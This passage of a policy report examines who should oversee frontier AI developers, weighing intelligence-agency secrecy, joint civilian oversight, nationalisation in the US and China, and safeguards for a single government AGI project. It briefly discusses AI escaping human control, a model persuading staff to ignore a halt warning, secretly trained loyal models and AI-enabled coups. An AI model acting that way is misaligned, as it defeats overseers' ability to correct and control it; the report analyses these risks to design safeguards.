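The summer's incidents are good evidence against handling AI failures in secret. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it found another while preparing for outside investigators. If an intelligence agency had classified the Hugging Face breach, it could still have warned other developers privately, but independent researchers and most legislators would not have known about it.

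Leicht warns that secrecy also reinforces itself. Once the important facts are classified, agencies can argue that only they understand the problem, and critics can't check that claim. The reply is that some facts do need protection, such as the layout of the system that guards a model's weights. An overseer could keep those details secret while publishing what went wrong, who was harmed and whether the company has fixed it.

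Strict vetting could exclude many of the industry's researchers, because American security clearances normally require citizenship. The June export order, for example, cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models for two weeks. Exclusion can also strengthen a rival. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California. He left for China five years later and led its missile programme.

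Developers could reduce this problem by requiring clearances only for people who can reach the weights directly. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut that group to a few dozen, though others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. Other researchers could still use the model through software that prevents them from copying the weights. Know-how is much harder to protect, because nearly everyone who improves a model understands part of how it works. Requiring clearances for all of them could harm American research more than occasional leaks would.

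The NSA's interest in keeping software flaws secret has already done harm. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use until someone stole its hacking tools, and it failed to report the flaw in time. Criminals or hostile states could then use the flaw, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack exploited it to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. An agency in charge of frontier models might similarly want to keep a dangerous ability for its own use.

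Defenders of the agencies can reply that people who break into networks for a living know best how to protect them. That is a good reason to have the agencies test a developer's security, but a weaker one for letting them decide which abilities a model should have, since they might be among the model's most eager users.

### Civilian and joint oversight

A purely civilian overseer would avoid many of these conflicts, but it might lack the staff and information to do the job. Mitch and colleagues found that the office enforcing American health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while reported breaches rose. At one point it had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so a small team could know each one well. But CAISI is still short of money and stable leadership.

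Joint oversight would combine the two kinds of expertise. The Commerce Department could publish the standards, inspect developers and impose penalties. The NSA and CISA could supply warnings and try to break into the developers' systems, while independent evaluators studied how the models behaved. Leicht favours outside evaluators because they spread expertise beyond the government and make it harder for intelligence agencies to claim that nobody else can do the work. Leicht also wants an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence about plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines.

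Shared responsibility can cause delay and let each agency blame another. For example, the NSA might warn that foreign spies have entered a developer's network, while Commerce officials doubt the evidence and don't want to interrupt an important release. A law would have to specify who decides. It could let the NSA require an immediate but brief security lockdown, but give it no say over how the model behaves or who may buy it. Commerce would then have to decide within days whether to extend or end the lockdown, and give its reasons in writing to cleared members of Congress.

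By contrast, the June 2026 order on early testing lets the NSA's director decide which models it covers. That is reasonable as long as the test concerns only hacking, but the NSA has no special expertise in biological risks or loss of control.

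## Government control or ownership of AI development

Security agencies can inspect a private developer without running it. A government that wanted more control could direct the company's research, buy part of it, or replace the industry with a single state project. People tend to call all three nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that formal ownership matters less than who keeps a model, who may use it and who decides when to release it. A state can gain much of that power while the company stays privately owned, which some researchers call soft nationalisation.

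### From contracts to ownership

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Influence through contracts and computing power | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause (January 2026) | State-owned companies build computing centres, and the state plans to buy and lease computing power |
| Equity stake | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel (August 2025), but no frontier developer | 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary (April 2021) |
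| Officials inside the company | No public example at a frontier developer | A state-appointed director at the same subsidiary |
| Single state-led project | Proposals only | No public example |
| Outright ownership | Trump ruled it out in September 2026 | Some state-owned companies train models, but most leading developers are private |

Officials can reward a cooperative developer with scarce resources even if the government owns no part of the company. jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier developer, describes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* how officials could press chip suppliers to serve that company first, speed up its electricity connections or make it easier for its foreign staff to get visas.

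The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor indicator of its control over that company. The US government got no board seat with its 10% stake in Intel, but its single "golden share" in US Steel lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. China's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary came with one of the three board seats.

By October 2026 the US government had announced no stake in a frontier developer. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) adds that Sam Altman had suggested every leading AI company do the same. In September Trump said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic and the administration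 denied having discussed a stake.

A stake would give the regulator a reason to protect the company's value, a conflict that *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises. If a hypothetical developer were worth $1 trillion, a safety order that cut its value by 10% would cost a 5% shareholder $5 billion. The government already has some interest in developers' success because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. But a shareholding is more visible, and Trump boasted that the Intel stake had made about "$60 billion". Equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman reportedly proposed, would at least give officials less reason to favour one of them.

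The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. Such an arrangement can make an agency depend on the company as much as it gives the agency influence over the company.

Some people want the government to take a much larger role in AI development. In a 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) (cited in Hastings-Woodhouse). Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of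 safety or fairness.

The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will tighten its control in stages and consider a takeover only after a crisis. It lists four possible triggers: a model with recognised dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

### How a single project could lower the risk

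In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines what would change if one project replaced the competing Western developers.

A single project would have no domestic competitor to beat, so its managers would have less reason to skip tests. The benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Companies also have reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research, such as wanting to look more responsible than their rivals.

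Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for a catastrophic mistake. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single project with the same risk. But developers use similar methods, so one hidden flaw might affect all five, in which case merging them would help less. The merged project might also be less careful than the companies it replaced.

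The argument about China is that a larger lead gives the United States time to stop and test. Suppose, using invented figures, that each American developer would need 12 months to build a certain system and China would need 18, which gives the United States a six-month lead. If pooling the American developers' chips halved the American time, the lead would grow to 12 months. The project could then spend most of that time on safety, slowing down at the most dangerous stage of development.

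A single project might also be easier to protect from theft. It would have fewer security systems to maintain, more money for each, and closer help from government experts. But it would be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might attack earlier and harder. Forethought thinks centralising would be more likely to keep out weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the strongest reason to try. This benefit doesn't depend on merging companies, because the government could provide or require strong security at several of them.

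### How a single project could raise the risk

China might respond by creating its own centralised project. In the example, if pooling chips cut China's time from 18 months to nine, the American lead would shrink to three months, half the lead before either country centralised. American centralisation lengthens the lead only if China still needs more than 12 months. Bureaucracy could reduce the American gain further. Forethought suggests that China might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips.

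The political effect could be just as harmful. A president who had created the project to beat China would find it hard to tell voters it should pause. The Cairo Review warns that each country already treats the other's closer ties with AI companies as evidence of militarisation. Chinese analysts point to Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, while American analysts often assume Chinese developers are effectively state-owned.

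Merging developers also creates a single point of failure. If managers chose a bad training method or ignored a warning, no other American company would be trying something different. Outsiders would find the mistake harder to notice because fewer people with the necessary expertise would work outside the project. In 2026, OpenAI's disclosures prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. A single secret project would have no competitor whose disclosures could prompt such a check.

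Power would also become more concentrated. Companies that compete for customers have to offer good models at reasonable prices, which spreads AI's benefits. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and the officials who supervise it. Forethought also argues that a president can pay close attention to only a few projects, so a single project would probably develop closer ties to the White House than any one of several would.

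### Using AI to seize power

People who try to seize power normally need soldiers, officials and technicians to obey them. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that could plan operations, break into networks, run the bureaucracy or control weapons would reduce the need for human cooperation. A small group with enough of these systems might be able to seize power even if soldiers and officials refused to help.

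A single project could make this easier in three ways:

- Its leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves, since no domestic rival would have anything comparable and no competitor would force them to sell.
- Someone could secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and fewer independent experts would be in a position to discover it.
- A president who controlled the project could order its systems to do what human staff would refuse to do.

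Keeping development private doesn't remove the danger, because a chief executive could also misuse a powerful model. Several developers with similar abilities would have some means of exposing or resisting one another. But a company with a very large lead could become almost as powerful as a state project. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

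Forethought concludes that centralising AI development is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but calls this very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on the chance that AI escapes human control, which Forethought puts below 10%. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a single project would cut that chance by a tenth but add two percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control is 10%, centralising prevents one percentage point of risk and adds two. If it is 50%, centralising prevents five and is worthwhile. The break-even point is 20%, so people who disagree only about the chance of losing control could reach opposite conclusions.

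A government could limit a central project to training and safety-testing the basic models, then require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would restore some competition. Forethought's main worry is that a powerful project could stop following its own rules, whereas a competitor doesn't depend on the leader's goodwill to exist.

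The danger could extend beyond one country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers an alternative in which governments build AGI jointly. Shared control would make it harder for one leader to use the project against everyone else, but the members would have to agree on who could pause it and how to protect its secrets. Forethought presents both works as unfinished.

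### What a state can and cannot seize

A state can take a developer's chips, buildings and power supply, and demand its model weights, training data and software. jhallard argues that a seized model would fall behind the best commercial ones within a few months, because the staff who could improve it might leave or stop trying.

Much of AI researchers' skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and can't fully write down. A researcher may sense that a training run is going wrong before any measurement shows why, or know which shortcuts are safe. High pay doesn't always produce a team that works well together. jhallard notes that Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, by early 2026, had not regained its place among the top American developers.

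In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces a company to remove a model's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers leave. Investors become nervous, so the government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats. Security clearances then divide the staff, customers leave, and the state ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field. The first people to leave are specialists in making models behave safely, so coercion might drive out the employees most likely to notice a danger.

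jhallard's scenario illustrates a mechanism but can't show how likely the outcome is. Anthropic still developed Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 after the February 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act, so strong pressure alone didn't cause a collapse. But the government never forced the company to retrain a model, and forced retraining is the step that starts the spiral in the scenario.

Some historical evidence suggests that coercion can work on skilled people. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber while a prisoner of the Soviet secret police. But unlike Tupolev, American AI researchers can resign. Most Manhattan Project scientists joined willingly, many because they feared a German bomb. A government facing an obvious foreign threat would therefore probably keep more researchers than one that seized a company over a contract dispute.

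If the US had a single AI project, losing staff could defeat its main purpose of staying ahead of Chinese developers. jhallard estimated the American lead at about seven months in early 2026. If a takeover halved the project's speed, that lead would disappear in 14 months. If there were several American companies, another could take the lead while the seized one declined.

The staff's bargaining power may not last, as jhallard acknowledges. Developers are trying to automate their research, and a company that depended on 15 executives and many AI agents would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers. Officials can replace executives or threaten them with personal liability. A government that waited could therefore gain control with less disruption. But automation would also remove one of the main obstacles to an abuse of power, since AI agents trained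 to obey would not threaten to quit.

### Would the project obey its own safety rules?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a single government AI project, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. The project would stop before and after a model's main training run, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to more systems or computing power. At each stop, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Because researchers can't yet make a full safety case for much more capable models, the rule would probably cause real delays.

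A board of civilian experts would have to approve each step by a supermajority. Congress would give the board binding authority over technical safety, but not over how the country used its AI. The closest American precedents are the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The first can inspect weapons sites, but the Energy Department can reject its advice. The second has a broader remit and issues binding rules for a whole industry.

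Any technical employee could also halt training immediately. The request would go through a designated colleague who avoided contact with the model, so that the model couldn't persuade that person to ignore the warning. The employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop the production line. A saboteur could abuse this power, but a one-hour halt would do little damage, whereas a model that escaped during an hour of discussion could do much more.

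A single project has the advantage that it could apply one set of limits without losing ground to a less careful American company. But Hastings-Woodhouse admits that fear of a foreign rival could lead the project to accept more risk, and the temptation to break the limits would be strongest when they mattered most.

The record of earlier government projects is mixed. Even in wartime, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the first atomic test in 1945 could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded before the test that it could not. But the project continued after the surrender of Germany, the rival that had prompted it. Four physicists advised the committee on the bomb's use but had no vote, and the government used the bomb on Japan although some scientists had petitioned against it.

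The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is a closer parallel to a formal checkpoint under pressure. In January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail and advised against launching the next day. NASA officials challenged the advice, the contractor's managers reversed it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA had a review process, but the engineers could not stop the launch themselves. The accident supports giving technical staff the power to stop a launch.

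The board's independence would depend on how easily a president could replace its members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. If an AI board had five members under the same limit and needed four votes to proceed, at least one vote would have to come from outside the president's party. That protection would disappear if the president could fire members who voted no. In June 2025 Trump fired Nuclear Regulatory Commission member Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

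Congress could require that its members with security clearances receive a written explanation whenever anyone overruled the board. This would make violations harder to hide but wouldn't reduce the fear of falling behind. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a separate research programme on ways to check whether other countries have stopped training, which might reduce that fear. It could study how to detect hidden training from energy use, for example, or how to build limits into AI chips. A president who could verify that China had paused would have much less reason to override a pause at home.

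### State control in China

Beijing rarely needs to take over its leading AI developers because it can influence them through registration rules, data laws, security reviews, public contracts and computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and describes the common assumption in Washington that Beijing could nationalise these companies overnight as partly true but mostly misleading.

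The Chinese government also has reasons not to take over its leading AI developers. They depend on ambitious engineers, private customers and open research, and a takeover could cause them to lose all three. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private firms in the economy. Beijing has also learned that a crackdown can do serious harm. In November 2020 regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, the finance company founded by Jack Ma, and the wider campaign that followed badly damaged investors' confidence in Chinese technology companies.

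State direction can unintentionally slow AI development. People familiar with DeepSeek told the Financial Times in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. Technical problems reportedly forced it to return to Nvidia chips for training. The officials wanted to reduce dependence on American suppliers, so any effect on safety was accidental.

China has also used its control to restrict what models say. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure that content upholds "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion have needed a security assessment. The state can therefore examine models before release, but the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

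There is less evidence of caution about catastrophes. An official Chinese framework published in September 2025 lists loss of control and help with weapons among AI's dangers, but it is not binding. Three Chinese companies made the Seoul promise to publish safety policies, but none was among the 12 companies that METR found had kept it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 even though the model's safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests.

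These examples don't prove that state control made Chinese developers less careful. Their models have usually been less capable than the best American ones, so the companies may have seen less need for safeguards, and officials may have imposed restrictions that outsiders can't see. But the public record gives little support to the idea that more state control automatically brings more caution. China's "AI Plus" programme, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, also gives officials a reason to want faster deployment.

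Sources disagree about how closely Chinese AI companies work with the military. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry, and contrasts this with Anthropic's and OpenAI's work for American agencies. But a senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. If Chinese developers do work less closely with their military than American developers do with theirs, a US government takeover justified by the need to match China could encourage Beijing to draw its own developers into military work.

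A serious accident could also lead Beijing to use its powers differently. According to The Cairo Review, Beijing would first tighten licensing, restrict computing power or issue direct instructions, and would seize a company only if those measures failed. Such measures could quickly stop a dangerous training run if officials knew about it and wanted to stop it.
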